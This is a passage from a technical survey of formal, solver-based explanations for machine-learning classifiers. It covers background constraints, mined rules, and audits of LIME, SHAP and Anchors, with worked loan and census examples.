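*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, ICLR 2026) addresses these problems with two simplifications. First, it considers only small changes to the input, for example at most 0.05 in the brightness of each pixel. An explanation is then a set of pixels that guarantees the class as long as all other pixels stay within these limits, which is much weaker than a guarantee for the whole feature space. Second, it replaces the exact solver with a method that calculates linear upper and lower bounds on the network's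 output. If these bounds show that the class cannot change, the result is reliable, but they can be too loose to show this even when it is true.

The bounds make it possible to free many features at once, letting them all vary. Features that can be freed separately cannot always be freed together. The loan applicant, for example, can do without the guarantor or the collateral but not without both. FAME therefore adds up the most that each freed pixel could contribute to a rival class. Suppose the predicted class has a guaranteed lead of 10 over its only rival, and three pixels could reduce this lead by at most 2, 3 and 7. The method can free the first two pixels together, because their total of 5 is below 10, but not all three, because their total of 12 exceeds it. With several rival classes, the freed pixels must stay within the limit for each one, so choosing as many pixels as possible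 becomes a knapsack problem. A fast greedy method gets close to the best solution.

FAME repeats this with tighter bounds, each time considering only inputs in which a limited number of the remaining pixels change. It then tests the remaining pixels one at a time. To find pixels that must stay in the explanation, it searches for adversarial examples that change only one further pixel. The number of pixels still undecided limits how far the result can be from a minimal explanation. If the network is small enough, the exact tool VERIX+ can decide these pixels. On medium-sized and large networks, Boumazouza and colleagues report smaller explanations and shorter running times than with VERIX+ alone.

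Their largest test used a ResNet, a type of network with shortcuts between layers, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. They describe the result as the first formal explanation of this kind for a ResNet on CIFAR-10. The network was a compact benchmark model with five convolutional layers, and each colour value could change by at most 2 on a scale of 255. VERIX+ ran out of time or memory. A single round freed only 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels on average, but repeated rounds freed 476 in about 32 minutes.

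The reported average for the complete procedure is only 241 freed pixels, although its additional tests should increase the number. The two averages may come from different sets of images. Either way, more than half of the pixels remain in the explanation, even though the allowed changes are too small to see. A user learns that the predicted class will not change if the freed pixels change slightly, but not which part of the photograph the network relied on.

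Computing exact FFA for such a network is still far from feasible. FFA counts minimal sets, but FAME returns only one set, which may contain unnecessary pixels, and the order-free search cannot list the others. Even if a decision by the ResNet had only 15,781 AXps, the average for the 10×10 images of the digits 1 and 3, finding them at 32 minutes each would take almost a year.

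## Explanations that ignore impossible inputs

A solver tests whether a set of features is sufficient by looking for a counterexample anywhere in the feature space, even among inputs that cannot occur. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) shows the effect on a model for the simplified "adult" census data. The model is a decision list, a series of if-then rules in which the first matching rule determines the class. It predicts an income of at least 50,000 dollars for married people with the relationship entry "husband" or "wife" who did not drop out of school and do not work in services, and a lower income for everyone else.

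One record describes a married man with a high-school education who works in sales and whose Relationship value is "husband". The only AXp for his high-income prediction is {Education, Status, Occupation, Relationship}, where Status is marital status. The AXp has to include Status because the feature space contains unmarried husbands, for whom the model predicts a low income. Since every real husband is married, Status is redundant given Relationship. CXps can instead include too few features. {Status} is a CXp because changing marital status alone lowers the prediction, but the changed input is an unmarried husband, which is impossible.

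A background constraint is an assumption about which inputs are possible, such as "husband implies married". Under this constraint, {Education, Occupation, Relationship} is sufficient and {Status} is no longer a CXp.

### AXps and CXps under constraints

*Sufficient Reasons for Classifier Decisions in the Presence of Domain Constraints* (Gorji and Rubin, 2022) defines AXps for Boolean classifiers by treating the classifier as undefined on impossible inputs. A set of fixed values is then sufficient for a "yes" if no possible input with those values gets a "no", and an AXp is again a minimal sufficient set. For example, if doctors never prescribe drugs A and B together, the explanation "drug A and not drug B" shrinks to "drug A".

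Existing algorithms can compute these explanations if one first changes the classifier's output to "yes" on all impossible inputs. Changing it to "no" instead makes explanations longer, because the fixed values must then also guarantee that the input is possible. An earlier version of the work, Gorji and Rubin's *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021), includes an example with a model that predicts recovery from head injuries. The model encodes five categorical variables, such as age group, as 25 yes-or-no fields, and exactly one field per variable must be true. For one patient, using "yes" for impossible inputs gives an explanation with three fields, while the only explanation using "no" lists all 25.

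Yu and colleagues extend the definition to any model that a solver can handle, and to CXps. Let $\varphi(\mathbf{x})$ be true if the input $\mathbf{x}$ meets all the constraints. A constrained AXp is a smallest-by-inclusion set *X* that satisfies

$$\forall \mathbf{x} \in \mathbb{F}:\quad \Big(\bigwedge_{i \in X} x_i = v_i \;\wedge\; \varphi(\mathbf{x})\Big) \;\rightarrow\; \kappa(\mathbf{x}) = \kappa(\mathbf{v})$$

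and a constrained CXp is a smallest-by-inclusion set *Y* that satisfies

$$\exists \mathbf{x} \in \mathbb{F}:\quad \Big(\bigwedge_{i \notin Y} x_i = v_i\Big) \;\wedge\; \varphi(\mathbf{x}) \;\wedge\; \kappa(\mathbf{x}) \neq \kappa(\mathbf{v})$$

These definitions differ from the ordinary ones only in the condition $\varphi(\mathbf{x})$. In practice, one adds the background constraints to those that describe the model and runs the same procedures as before.

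### The loan with a constraint

Suppose nobody can have a guarantor (*b*) without proof of income (*a*), perhaps because guarantors insist on seeing it. Four of the sixteen combinations in the original loan example are then impossible. The applicant still has *a*, *b* and collateral (*c*) but no long credit history (*d*), and the model still approves anyone with *a* and at least one of the other three.

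The solver now has a sixth constraint, "if *b*, then *a*". To test {b}, it assumes *b* and "not *p*", where *p* stands for approval. The new constraint forces *a*, and *a* and *b* together force *p*, which contradicts "not *p*". So the guarantor alone is sufficient. The alphabetical pass, which returned {a, c} before, now drops *a*, keeps *b*, drops *c* and *d*, and returns {b}.

| | Without the constraint | With the constraint |
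|---|---|---|
| AXps | {a, b}, {a, c} | {b}, {a, c} |
| CXps | {a}, {b, c} | {a, b}, {b, c} |

{a} is no longer a CXp because changing a alone would require an applicant with a guarantor but no proof of income. An applicant with neither has only the collateral, and the model refuses the loan, so {a, b} is a CXp.

Losing the proof of income is enough to change the decision, because the guarantor then goes too, so {a, b} doesn't mean that the applicant has to suffer two separate losses. The set contains both features because a CXp holds everything outside it fixed. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) defines a stronger kind of explanation that avoids this. It states which features change, which must stay the same, and which may take any value without affecting the new class. For the loan, one such explanation is that without proof of income the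 model refuses, whatever the other three features are. This is true of possible and impossible applicants alike, and it doesn't require the guarantor to stay. The definition has no background constraints, however, so in other cases the explanation may still rest on an impossible input.

Constrained explanations do not depend on how the model treats impossible inputs, one of the properties Gorji and Rubin require. Suppose a second lender approves anyone with a guarantor, even without proof of income, and otherwise follows the same rule as the first. The two models agree on all twelve possible applicants. Without the constraint, this applicant's AXps are {a, b} and {a, c} for the first model and {b} and {a, c} for the second. With the constraint, they are {b} and {a, c} for both. This suits someone who only cares about possible applicants, but an auditor could not tell from the constrained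 explanations which rule a lender uses.

### When the instance itself is impossible

These definitions make sense only if the instance meets the constraints. Suppose a clerk's error produces a record with a guarantor and collateral but no proof of income. The first lender's model refuses the loan. Under the constraint, lacking proof of income ensures refusal, but having a guarantor ensures approval, since every possible applicant with a guarantor has proof of income. Both statements are true of all possible applicants, but this record meets both conditions, so the statements imply opposite decisions for it.

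An impossible instance can also have vacuous explanations. Suppose a lender's model uses only collateral and therefore approves the faulty record. Under the constraint, one AXp is {c}, as it should be. The other is {a, b}, two features that the model does not use. It counts as sufficient because no possible input combines a guarantor with missing proof of income, so there is no counterexample. If the record had no collateral and the model refused it, {a, b} would also be an AXp for the refusal.

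Gorji and Rubin therefore define explanations only for instances that meet the constraints, and Yu and colleagues make the same assumption in their theorems. Cooper and Amgoud also require the fixed values in the explanation to be compatible with the constraints, but this is always true if the whole instance meets them. Checking the instance first takes little effort and is worth doing, because a violation means that either the record or the constraint is wrong.

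The same problem affects explanations computed from a sample. Cooper and Amgoud observe that such an explanation is an AXp under the artificial constraint that only the inputs in the sample are possible. In their example, a mouse is a mammal because it feeds its young milk, and an eagle is not a mammal because it lays eggs. Both explanations may hold for every animal in the sample, but they contradict each other for a platypus, which feeds its young milk and lays eggs.

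### Why AXps shrink and CXps grow

Every ordinary AXp contains a constrained AXp. If a set of features guarantees the class for all inputs, it also guarantees the class for the possible ones. Some of its features may be unnecessary once impossible inputs are ignored, and the usual pass can drop them one at a time until it reaches a constrained AXp. In the loan example, {a, b} shrinks to {b}, and {a, c} stays the same. Gorji and Rubin proved this result for Boolean classifiers, and Yu and colleagues generalized it.

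For CXps, the relation is reversed, and every constrained CXp contains an ordinary one. If changing the features in *Y* can produce a possible input with a different class, it can produce the same input without the constraints. Removing any unnecessary features from *Y* then gives an ordinary CXp. In the loan example, the constrained CXp {a, b} contains the ordinary CXp {a}, and {b, c} is a CXp with or without the constraints.

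As a result, adding constraints cannot make the shortest AXp longer or the shortest CXp shorter. Yu and colleagues call the second result surprising, since one might expect background knowledge to simplify both kinds of explanation. But a longer CXp is no worse if the shorter one described an impossible change.

### Duality under constraints

The constrained AXps are still exactly the minimal hitting sets of the constrained CXps, and vice versa. The earlier proof still works because it uses only the inputs that the two definitions refer to, and both definitions now refer only to possible inputs. In the loan example, the minimal sets that hit both {b} and {a, c} are {a, b} and {b, c}.

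The search algorithms for AXps and CXps rely on this duality, so they also work under constraints. Yu and colleagues say that adding the constraints causes no overhead in a solver-based method. But for models that are easy to explain without a solver, constraints can make the task much harder. For example, suppose a decision tree with a single test approves if feature *e* is true and refuses otherwise, and the constraint is "*e* is true or the other features satisfy the formula *F*". For an instance in which *e* is true, the empty set is sufficient exactly when *F* is unsatisfiable, because otherwise some possible input has *e* false and is refused. Explaining even this tree can therefore be as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary formula is satisfiable.

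*Deriving Provably Correct Explanations for Decision Trees* (2024), which studies how constraints affect complexity, notes that a tree's conditions are usually dependent when it learns from numerical or categorical data. For instance, anyone over 30 is also over 20. The explanation library PyXAI can use such dependencies to prevent impossible explanations, according to the *Theories* page of its documentation.

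### Marital status in a decision list

Yu and colleagues give another decision list for the census data:

1. If Status is "married", predict at least 50,000 dollars.
2. Otherwise, if Sex is "male" and Relationship is not "husband", predict less.
3. Otherwise, predict at least 50,000 dollars.

The instance is a separated man with the relationship entry "not in family", so the second rule applies. Without constraints, the only AXp is {Status, Relationship, Sex}, and each of these features is a CXp by itself. The constraint in the example is that a man who is not in a family is separated. (This holds in the six sample records in the paper, though not for men in general.)

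Status then drops out of the AXp, because the other two features already imply that the man is separated. {Status} is also no longer a CXp, because it depended on changing his status to "married" while leaving him "not in family", and the constraint rules out that combination.

The table also shows what happens with a second constraint, "husband implies married".

| Constraints | AXps | CXps |
|---|---|---|
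| none | {Status, Relationship, Sex} | {Status}, {Relationship}, {Sex} |
| first only | {Relationship, Sex} | {Relationship}, {Sex} |
| both | {Relationship, Sex}, {Status, Sex} | {Status, Relationship}, {Sex} |

Yu and colleagues state that {Status, Relationship} is a CXp under the first constraint alone, but this set is not minimal, because changing the relationship to "husband" is enough to raise the prediction and the first constraint allows a separated husband. With both constraints, a separated husband is impossible and their CXp is correct. But the second constraint also brings Status back into an AXp, because a separated man cannot be a husband and so must fall under the second rule. Whether marital status is relevant to this prediction therefore depends on which true constraints about marriage are included.

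### CXps that disappear

Every constrained CXp contains an ordinary one, but an ordinary CXp is not always part of a constrained one. Yu and colleagues prove this with a classifier that determines whether the sum of three binary features *a*, *b* and *c* is odd or even. The instance is (1, 1, 1), whose sum is odd, and the constraint is *a* = *b*.

Without the constraint, changing any one feature makes the sum even, so the CXps are {a}, {b} and {c}. With it, *a* and *b* can only change together, which changes the sum by two and leaves it odd. Only changing *c* can make the sum even, so {c} is the only constrained CXp. The set {a, c} can also change the class, but it is not minimal because it contains {c}. So no constrained CXp contains *a*, and adding features to an ordinary CXp until the change becomes possible does not always produce a constrained CXp. By duality, {c} is also the only constrained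 AXp, whereas the only ordinary AXp is {a, b, c}.

Yu and colleagues' own decision list is a counterexample to their claim that such cases do not arise in practice, because under the first constraint no CXp contains Status.

### How constraints change the number of explanations

The examples so far might suggest that one could compute ordinary AXps and then delete every feature that the others imply. An example from Gorji and Rubin shows that this isn't enough. A company uses a classifier to select computer science graduates for interviews, based on whether they took Logic (L), Knowledge Representation (K), Probability (P) and Artificial Intelligence (A). The university has three rules:

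- Every student takes P or L.
- A requires P.
- K requires A or L.

Nine of the sixteen combinations of courses satisfy these rules. A graduate who took all four courses gets an interview, and the ordinary AXps are {L, K} and {K, P}. With the constraints, the only AXp is {K}. K implies neither L nor P, because a student can qualify for K by taking A without L, or L without P. Deleting implied features would therefore leave both AXps unchanged. The solver finds {K} because it considers the constraints and the classifier together. Every student who took K also took L or A, and anyone who took A also took P. Either L or P is enough for an interview when combined with K.

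Here two explanations merge into one, but constraints can also add explanations. For the patient in the head-injury example, the only ordinary AXp fixes four fields: the patient is not in age group 6, not in age group 7, and has particular values for motor response and pupils. The constraint that everyone belongs to exactly one age group creates a shorter alternative, which replaces the first two fields with "in age group 1". No ordinary AXp contains this new explanation. The new explanation covers fewer patients, because the original also applies to age groups 2 to 5. Gorji and Rubin see no general reason to prefer the shorter explanation to the broader one, so they return both.

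They count these as two explanations rather than eight because they group those that cover the same possible patients and count each group once. This grouping also affects FFA scores.

The increase is larger for a decision tree that predicts from a tic-tac-toe board whether the crosses player has won. One board has 8 explanations without constraints and 11 if no square can hold both a cross and a nought. If the board must also result from alternating moves with crosses first, there are 46, and no two of them cover exactly the same possible boards.

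## Where background constraints come from and how much they shorten explanations

A single constraint about husbands can determine whether an explanation mentions marital status, so it matters who chooses the constraints. PyXAI's documentation distinguishes background knowledge that experts supply from knowledge that follows from the nature of the data. A program can also search the training data for regularities between features, which requires no expert but can turn up coincidences.

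### Constraints from experts and from the encoding

An expert can state a rule that holds beyond any one dataset. For example, if a university requires Probability for its Artificial Intelligence course, that rule will also hold for next year's students. But somebody has to think of each rule and write it down.

Constraints from the encoding don't take this effort. For example, everyone belongs to exactly one age group, and anyone over 30 is also over 20. Every correctly encoded input meets these constraints, and PyXAI can apply them once the user specifies the feature types.

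*REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) describes a tool that explains decision trees using constraints from both sources. The tool generates the encoding constraints itself and lets the user add others as linear equations or inequalities. With fields coded as 0 or 1, "husband implies married" becomes "husband ≤ married".

One demonstration treats a low-income prediction for a 19-year-old in the "adult" census data as a refused credit application. The tree has two routes to a different outcome. One requires a higher capital gain, and the other requires both a higher capital gain and a higher age. Once the user declares that age cannot change, only the first route remains. The closest input that would be approved then differs from the applicant's only in its capital gain, which is just above 5,119 dollars.

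The constraint "age cannot change" links an applicant to a changed version of the same applicant. It doesn't rule out any applicant, so it is not a background constraint in the earlier sense. It can remove a contrastive explanation, but it cannot shorten an AXp. "Age lies between 0 and 120" does rule out inputs, so it could remove a contrastive explanation or shorten an AXp. REASONX accepts both kinds of constraint.

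In a test with a tree of depth 5, REASONX found an average of 14.4 contrastive rules per input without user constraints and 12.5 when race and sex had to stay the same. In another test, constraints made the contrastive rules longer, at least partly because each rule also lists the constraints. REASONX explains a classification by giving the whole path through the tree, without looking for an AXp, so the explanation can contain unnecessary conditions.

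For boosted trees and neural networks, REASONX explains a surrogate, a decision tree trained to imitate the model. On the adult data, a surrogate of depth 5 agreed with a boosted-tree model on 94.8% of inputs. A rule that always holds for the surrogate may therefore be wrong for the model, and the tool uses sampling to estimate how often the rule is right for the model.

### Mining rules from the training data

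Yu and colleagues mine if-then rules with a MaxSAT solver. Such a solver takes hard constraints, all of which it must satisfy, and soft constraints, of which it satisfies as many as possible. Here the hard constraints require a rule to have no exception in the training data, and the soft ones favour short rules. The method works as follows:

1. Delete the column with the classes, since background constraints concern only the inputs.
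2. Pick a feature value, such as "married", and treat it as if it were the class to predict.
3. Ask the solver for a rule that predicts this value without exception and would have exceptions if it lost any of its conditions. Record the rule, block it, and ask for another.
4. When no rule is left, or the search reaches a limit set by the user, go on to the next value and then to the next feature.

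With "married" as the class, the six sample records in their paper give the rules "if husband, then married" and "if wife, then married". With "husband" as the class, the same records give "if married and male, then husband".

The same fact can be written as several rules. "If married and male, then husband" and "if male and not a husband, then not married" are both logically equivalent to the clause "not married, or not male, or husband". After finding the first rule, the solver would otherwise find the second when it reached marital status. A clause with *k* parts corresponds to *k* such rules. The method therefore blocks each rule as a clause, which removes all its duplicates at once and, according to Yu and colleagues, makes the search much faster.

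The rules listed for the six records also include "if married and female, then wife". But all three women in these records are wives, so "if female, then wife" has no exceptions either, and the method should return this shorter rule, which is false of women in general. The method cannot distinguish a fact about marriage from a coincidence in the sample, although a larger sample makes coincidences rarer. It can also miss a true rule, because one husband wrongly recorded as separated would eliminate "if husband, then married".

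A limit on the size of rules, counting the conclusion as well as the conditions, saves time and also keeps the rules from excluding every input except the training rows. Without a limit, every combination of values missing from the training data would yield a rule that the combination never occurs, because the data contain no exception to it. If all these rules were kept, the resulting AXps would be those that Cooper and Amgoud compute from a sample.

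### Comparison with Eclat

Eclat is an established algorithm for mining association rules, which describe values that tend to occur together. Such algorithms usually look for rules that apply to many rows, even if the rules have some exceptions. For the comparison, Yu and colleagues set Eclat to return only rules without exceptions.

Their own method was as fast or faster on most datasets. It handled all 62 datasets in the test, while Eclat handled 58. It listed all rules within 30 seconds for 59 datasets and took up to 50 minutes for the other three.

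Eclat returned more rules only because it cannot express "not". If a feature has the values 0, 1 and 2, the MaxSAT method can write "if $x_1$ is not 0, then $x_2$ is 1", while Eclat needs one rule for $x_1 = 1$ and another for $x_1 = 2$. The extra rules made some of the later explanations slower to compute but did not change the overall effect on explanation size. Audemard, Coste-Marquis and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Association Rules for Better Predictions and Better Explanations*, also mine rules that may contain negations, and use them both to improve the AXps and to make decision trees and random forests more accurate.

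### How reliable the mined rules are

On average, the MaxSAT method found 2,116 rules per dataset, or 1,964 with a size limit of five. Yu and colleagues tested the rules by five-fold cross-validation. They mined rules from four fifths of the data, checked them on the remaining fifth, and repeated this for each fifth. The average accuracy of a rule was 99.08% without a size limit and between 99.06% and 99.35% for sizes one to five.

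This accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because a rule counts as wrong only for inputs that violate it, and as correct for every input it does not apply to. If 2% of people meet a rule's conditions and its conclusion is false for half of them, only 1% of people violate the rule, so its accuracy is 99%.

The solver also assumes all the rules at once, so the more important figure is how often a new input breaks at least one of them. Yu and colleagues do not report this figure, and the average error rate per rule does not determine it. With 2,116 rules that are wrong for 0.92% of inputs on average, the average input breaks about 19. Both numbers are averages over many datasets, so this is only a rough guide to any one of them. The share of inputs that break at least one rule could be anywhere from 0.92%, if the violations are concentrated in a few strange inputs, to 100%, if they are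 spread evenly. This share would be easy to count on the test data.

Yu and colleagues suggest dropping rules that are not accurate enough on test or validation data. This would remove the worst coincidences, but a rule can still be false even if the held-out data also contain no exceptions to it.

### How much shorter the explanations get

The main experiment used 24 public datasets. Yu and colleagues divided numerical features into four, five or six intervals, which produced 62 versions of the data. The 62 results are therefore not independent. For each version, they trained decision lists, boosted trees and binarized neural networks. They computed up to twenty of the smallest AXps and CXps for every test input, with and without the mined rules of size up to five.

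The table shows the average size of the smallest explanation for three of the datasets, with numerical features divided into six intervals. "Compas" contains criminal-risk scores and "lending" concerns loans.

| Dataset | Model | AXp without rules | AXp with rules | CXp without rules | CXp with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | decision list | 7.46 | 3.65 | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| adult | boosted trees | 5.02 | 2.84 | 1.10 | 2.13 |
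| adult | neural network | 7.51 | 3.00 | 1.40 | 2.15 |
| compas | decision list | 5.65 | 3.74 | 1.01 | 1.15 |
| compas | boosted trees | 3.91 | 3.09 | 1.06 | 1.15 |
| compas | neural network | 4.40 | 2.79 | 1.19 | 1.30 |
| lending | decision list | 5.30 | 4.30 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| lending | boosted trees | 1.99 | 1.80 | 1.00 | 2.04 |
| lending | neural network | 4.36 | 2.49 | 1.35 | 1.90 |

The theorems about constraints predict the direction of these changes but not their size. On the adult data, the rules shortened the smallest AXp by 43% to 60%. On a fourth dataset, about reoffending, the average length fell from 9.51 features to 5.58 for decision lists and from 6.04 to 4.04 for boosted trees.

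For boosted trees on the lending data, the rules shortened the smallest AXp by only a tenth, because it averaged just two features without them. They had a larger effect on the smallest CXp, which doubled from about one feature to two on average. Without the rules, changing one feature was enough to change the class of practically every test input, so many of those single changes must have led to inputs that the rules exclude.

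For some inputs, the effect was much larger. The smallest AXp of one decision-list prediction fell from 14 features to 2, and a smallest CXp grew from 1 feature to 14. These cases should be checked for rule violations, because an input that breaks a rule can have a vacuous AXp, like the clerk's faulty loan record. A CXp for such an input has to repair the violation as well as change the class, so it tends to be longer. Yu and colleagues do not report whether any explained inputs broke a rule, so it is unclear whether such inputs contribute to the averages.

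Shorter AXps also don't show that the rules are true, because false rules can shorten them too. If a miner returned thousands of rules that hold only by coincidence, the AXps would be much shorter.

The experiment does not measure the effect of the rules on FFA scores, because it stopped at twenty AXps per input. The averages are also for the smallest AXp, and a single pass over the features may return a longer one.

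### Running time with and without rules

The next table gives the average time to compute one explanation over all 62 datasets, in milliseconds.

| Model | AXp without rules | AXp with rules | CXp without rules | CXp with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision lists | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Boosted trees | 80 | 82 | 97 | 151 |
| Neural networks | 196 | 152 | 179 | 199 |

Yu and colleagues conclude from plots of the individual datasets that the rules make AXps significantly faster to compute for all three kinds of model. The averages support this for decision lists and neural networks but not for boosted trees. Yu and colleagues also describe the time to compute CXps for boosted trees as unchanged, although the average rose by more than half. A few slow datasets could account for both discrepancies, since they affect an average more than the look of a plot.

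For decision lists, CXps took longer partly because they contained more features, which requires more solver calls. These times exclude the mining, which has to happen only once per dataset. All the differences are small in absolute terms, so speed is hardly a reason to use or avoid constraints for models of this size.

### Finding the rules that an explanation relies on

Nobody will read 2,000 rules before trusting an explanation. Yu and colleagues therefore give an algorithm that picks out the rules on which a particular AXp depends:

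1. Ask the solver whether the AXp is sufficient without any rules. If it is, report that it relies on none.
2. Otherwise, start with all the rules and go through them one at a time. Drop a rule if the AXp is still sufficient without it, and keep it if not.
3. Report the rules that remain.

This pass works like the one that finds an AXp, but on rules instead of features. In the loan example with the constraint "a guarantor implies proof of income", the AXps are {b} (guarantor) and {a, c} (proof of income and collateral). The algorithm reports that {b} relies on the constraint and {a, c} does not. Someone who knows of an applicant with a guarantor but no proof of income can then reject the constraint, and with it the explanation {b}. Computing a new AXp without the rejected rule takes a fraction of a second for the models in the experiment.

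The remaining rules are enough to support the AXp, and none of them is superfluous, but they may not be the only such set. Suppose the lender also assumes that a guarantor implies collateral and that collateral implies proof of income. Together, these two rules support {b} as well as the original constraint does. If the pass tests the original constraint first, it removes that constraint and reports the other two. A reader who doubts that a guarantor implies collateral might then reject {b}, even though the original constraint still supports it. It would be safer to delete the doubtful rule and test the AXp again with all the other rules.

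Yu and colleagues suggest that a similar algorithm would work for CXps, with the solver checking the condition for a CXp instead. Taken literally, this algorithm would always report that no rules were used, because a constrained CXp can still change the class without the constraints. The rules exclude smaller sets. In the loan example, {a, b} is a CXp only because the constraint prevents {a} from being one. The algorithm should therefore look for the rules that prevent a smaller set from being enough.

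Yu and colleagues checked their size limit by using the AXp version with rules of every size that the miner found. On the adult data, over 95% of the rules that contributed to an AXp had a size of five or less, and on compas over 98% had a size of four or less. On the reoffending data, however, between 26% and 29% of the contributing rules were larger than five, so the limit of five may have left some AXps on that dataset longer than necessary. They do not report how many rules a typical AXp relies on, so it is unclear whether a person could realistically check them.

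### Whether shorter explanations help people

No user study seems to have tested whether people understand or trust formal explanations better when constraints make them shorter, so this benefit is presumed. Yu and colleagues call the shorter AXps "presumably easier to interpret by humans". They define interpretability as conciseness, so their experiments could not have shown that short explanations are hard to interpret. Ignatiev and colleagues still treated interpretability as a matter of succinctness in 2026. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) cites a 1956 psychology paper on the limits of human cognition to support the case for short explanations. Those limits are a good reason to expect that a list of twenty features is too long, but they don't show that three features are better than five.

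Studies of other kinds of explanation suggest caution in assuming that shorter explanations are better. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), which studies software agents that act on beliefs, desires and intentions, finds that contrastive explanations are significantly shorter than full ones. It evaluates preference and effectiveness separately, because people may prefer less effective explanations. It also cites a study of autonomous vehicles in which contrastive explanations did not improve understanding compared with "why" explanations, but did help people decide who was accountable for a collision or near miss. In one comparison in *Explainable agency* (2024), which studies preferences for simple or complex explanations, people rated their own understanding at 5.73 with abstraction and 5.84 without it, and the difference was not significant.

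Constrained AXps raise a particular doubt because a mined rule may connect features in a way the reader has never heard of. If an explanation says "husband", it can safely leave out marital status, since everyone can fill that in. When the rule is unfamiliar, the AXp is still shorter, but the reader can't tell why the missing feature doesn't matter without looking up the rule, and the explanation plus its rules may be longer than the original AXp. A useful experiment would give people an ordinary AXp, a constrained one, or a constrained one with its rules, and ask them to predict the model's decisions on new inputs, as in the user study of Anchors. State and colleagues also leave user studies to future work, including how easily people can express what they know as constraints.

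## How LIME, SHAP and Anchors fare against formal checks

A solver can also check explanations from another tool. If a heuristic explainer names a set of features, the solver can look for a counterexample. If the explainer gives scores, researchers can compare them with a formal score such as FFA. Most of these tests come from researchers who also develop formal explainers.

The same explanation can do well on one test and badly on the other. For the earlier applicant who has debts but also proof of income, a guarantor and collateral, SHAP gives each of the three assets a positive score and the debts a negative score that is larger in absolute terms. The features with positive scores are exactly those in the only AXp, so SHAP passes the first test perfectly. But the published comparisons with FFA rank features by absolute score, which puts the debts first, whereas FFA puts them last.

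The opposite can happen too. In the original loan example, SHAP and FFA agree that proof of income matters most, but proof of income alone does not guarantee the classifier's decision.

### What an anchor promises

Of the three tools, only Anchors offers anything close to a guarantee of sufficiency, and its guarantee is weaker than a solver's. *MAnchors* (2025), which speeds up Anchors by reusing earlier rules, gives the current form of this guarantee. A rule's precision is the share of matching inputs with the same class. Among rules whose precision reaches a threshold with high probability, Anchors looks for the one with the widest coverage.

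*Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (2021) tests whether anchors meet a 95% precision threshold for a classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 5s. For a selection of images, the test uses a learned model of these digits to generate new ones that match the anchor. The share that kept the original image's class was much lower than 95%, and the paper calls the anchors overconfident. However, precision depends on the distribution of inputs. Anchors estimates it on inputs from its own sampling procedure, so an anchor may reach 95% there and fall short on realistic digits.

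### The audits of 2019

Two audits from 2019 used logic instead of sampling to check explanations. *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting* (Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues, 2019) encodes the model and an anchor as one formula, then uses an approximate model counter to estimate how many inputs support the anchor. In the loan example, a counter would find that seven of the eight inputs matching {a} support it. This method gives an anchor a score rather than only a pass or fail, and it weights every input in the feature space equally.

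Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, apply the stricter test to boosted trees. They call an explanation optimistic if it has a counterexample, and pessimistic if it is sufficient but contains unnecessary features. Their tool, XPlainer, repairs optimistic explanations and shortens pessimistic ones.

One example is a small model that sorts animals into seven classes. It classifies a pit viper as a reptile, and Anchors explains this with four properties: no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins. A toad in the same dataset has all four, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. An AXp for the pit viper has six properties: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail. The toad doesn't match this AXp, because it has four legs and no tail. Since the toad comes from the dataset, nobody can dismiss it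 as an impossible input. But one counterexample doesn't show that the anchor missed its precision target.

Anchors gave optimistic explanations for more than 99% of instances on two of the five datasets in the audit, and for more than 80% on two others. LIME gave pessimistic explanations more often than Anchors did, but neither tool was consistently better at avoiding optimistic ones.

These figures are weaker evidence against the explainers than they seem. A single counterexample anywhere in the feature space makes an explanation optimistic, and that space includes impossible inputs, such as unmarried husbands and animals that never existed. The audit doesn't separate failures that depend on such inputs from failures like the toad.

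### The audit with and without constraints

Yu and colleagues ran LIME, SHAP and Anchors with default settings on the datasets and models from their main experiment. They then checked every explanation twice, once over the whole feature space and once only over inputs that satisfy their mined rules.

LIME and SHAP give scores instead of sets, so Yu and colleagues formed each set from every feature whose score has the sign that supports the decision, however small the score. The table shows the average share of explanations that passed.

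| Explainer | Rules used in the check? | Decision lists | Boosted trees | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | no | 6% | 38% | 8% |
| LIME | yes | 31% | 61% | 48% |
| SHAP | no | 49% | 73% | 59% |
| SHAP | yes | 92% | 94% | 95% |
| Anchors | no | 24% | 14% | 7% |
| Anchors | yes | 74% | 73% | 70% |

Both checks test the same explanations. If a set passes only with the rules, every counterexample to it breaks at least one rule. For neural networks, this was true of more than 60% of all the anchors, so most of their failures in a check over the whole feature space come from inputs that the rules exclude.

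Adding rules can't lower these shares, because a feature set with no counterexamples still has none when the rules exclude some inputs. False rules also raise the shares, by excluding real counterexamples. Test inputs that break a rule raise them too, because any set containing the clashing features passes simply because no allowed input matches it, and large sets are the most likely to contain those features. The shares may instead be too low if the miner missed true constraints that would have let more explanations pass. Yu and colleagues say the figures with rules better reflect reality if the rules are valid, but they tested validity only for single rules.

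Even with the rules, more than a quarter of the anchors on decision lists and boosted trees had a counterexample that satisfied every rule. More than two thirds of LIME's feature sets for decision lists also had one.

### Why SHAP comes out ahead

SHAP's lead over Anchors is hard to interpret because the test favours large sets. A sufficient set stays sufficient when features are added, so a tool that always named every feature would score 100%. Anchors favours short rules because they tend to have wide coverage, while the sign rule does not favour small sets. The encoded adult data have 65 features, so if half of them had the right sign, the set would contain more than thirty. The smallest AXps for the same data averaged between five and eight features without background rules, and three or four with them.

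In the loan example, SHAP gives positive scores to the proof of income (*a*), the guarantor (*b*) and the collateral (*c*). The set {a, b, c} passes, although either {a, b} or {a, c} would be enough.

To see how often the sets that passed contained unnecessary features, Yu and colleagues had the solver shrink them. The vast majority of the correct sets from all three tools were not minimal, and the solver often removed a large part of them. It removed even more when it could use the rules, since they make more features unnecessary. Yu and colleagues show these differences in scatter plots but give no average, so readers can't correct SHAP's pass rate for the size of its sets. A fairer comparison would use the same number of features from each tool, for example by taking only the five highest-scoring features from LIME and SHAP.

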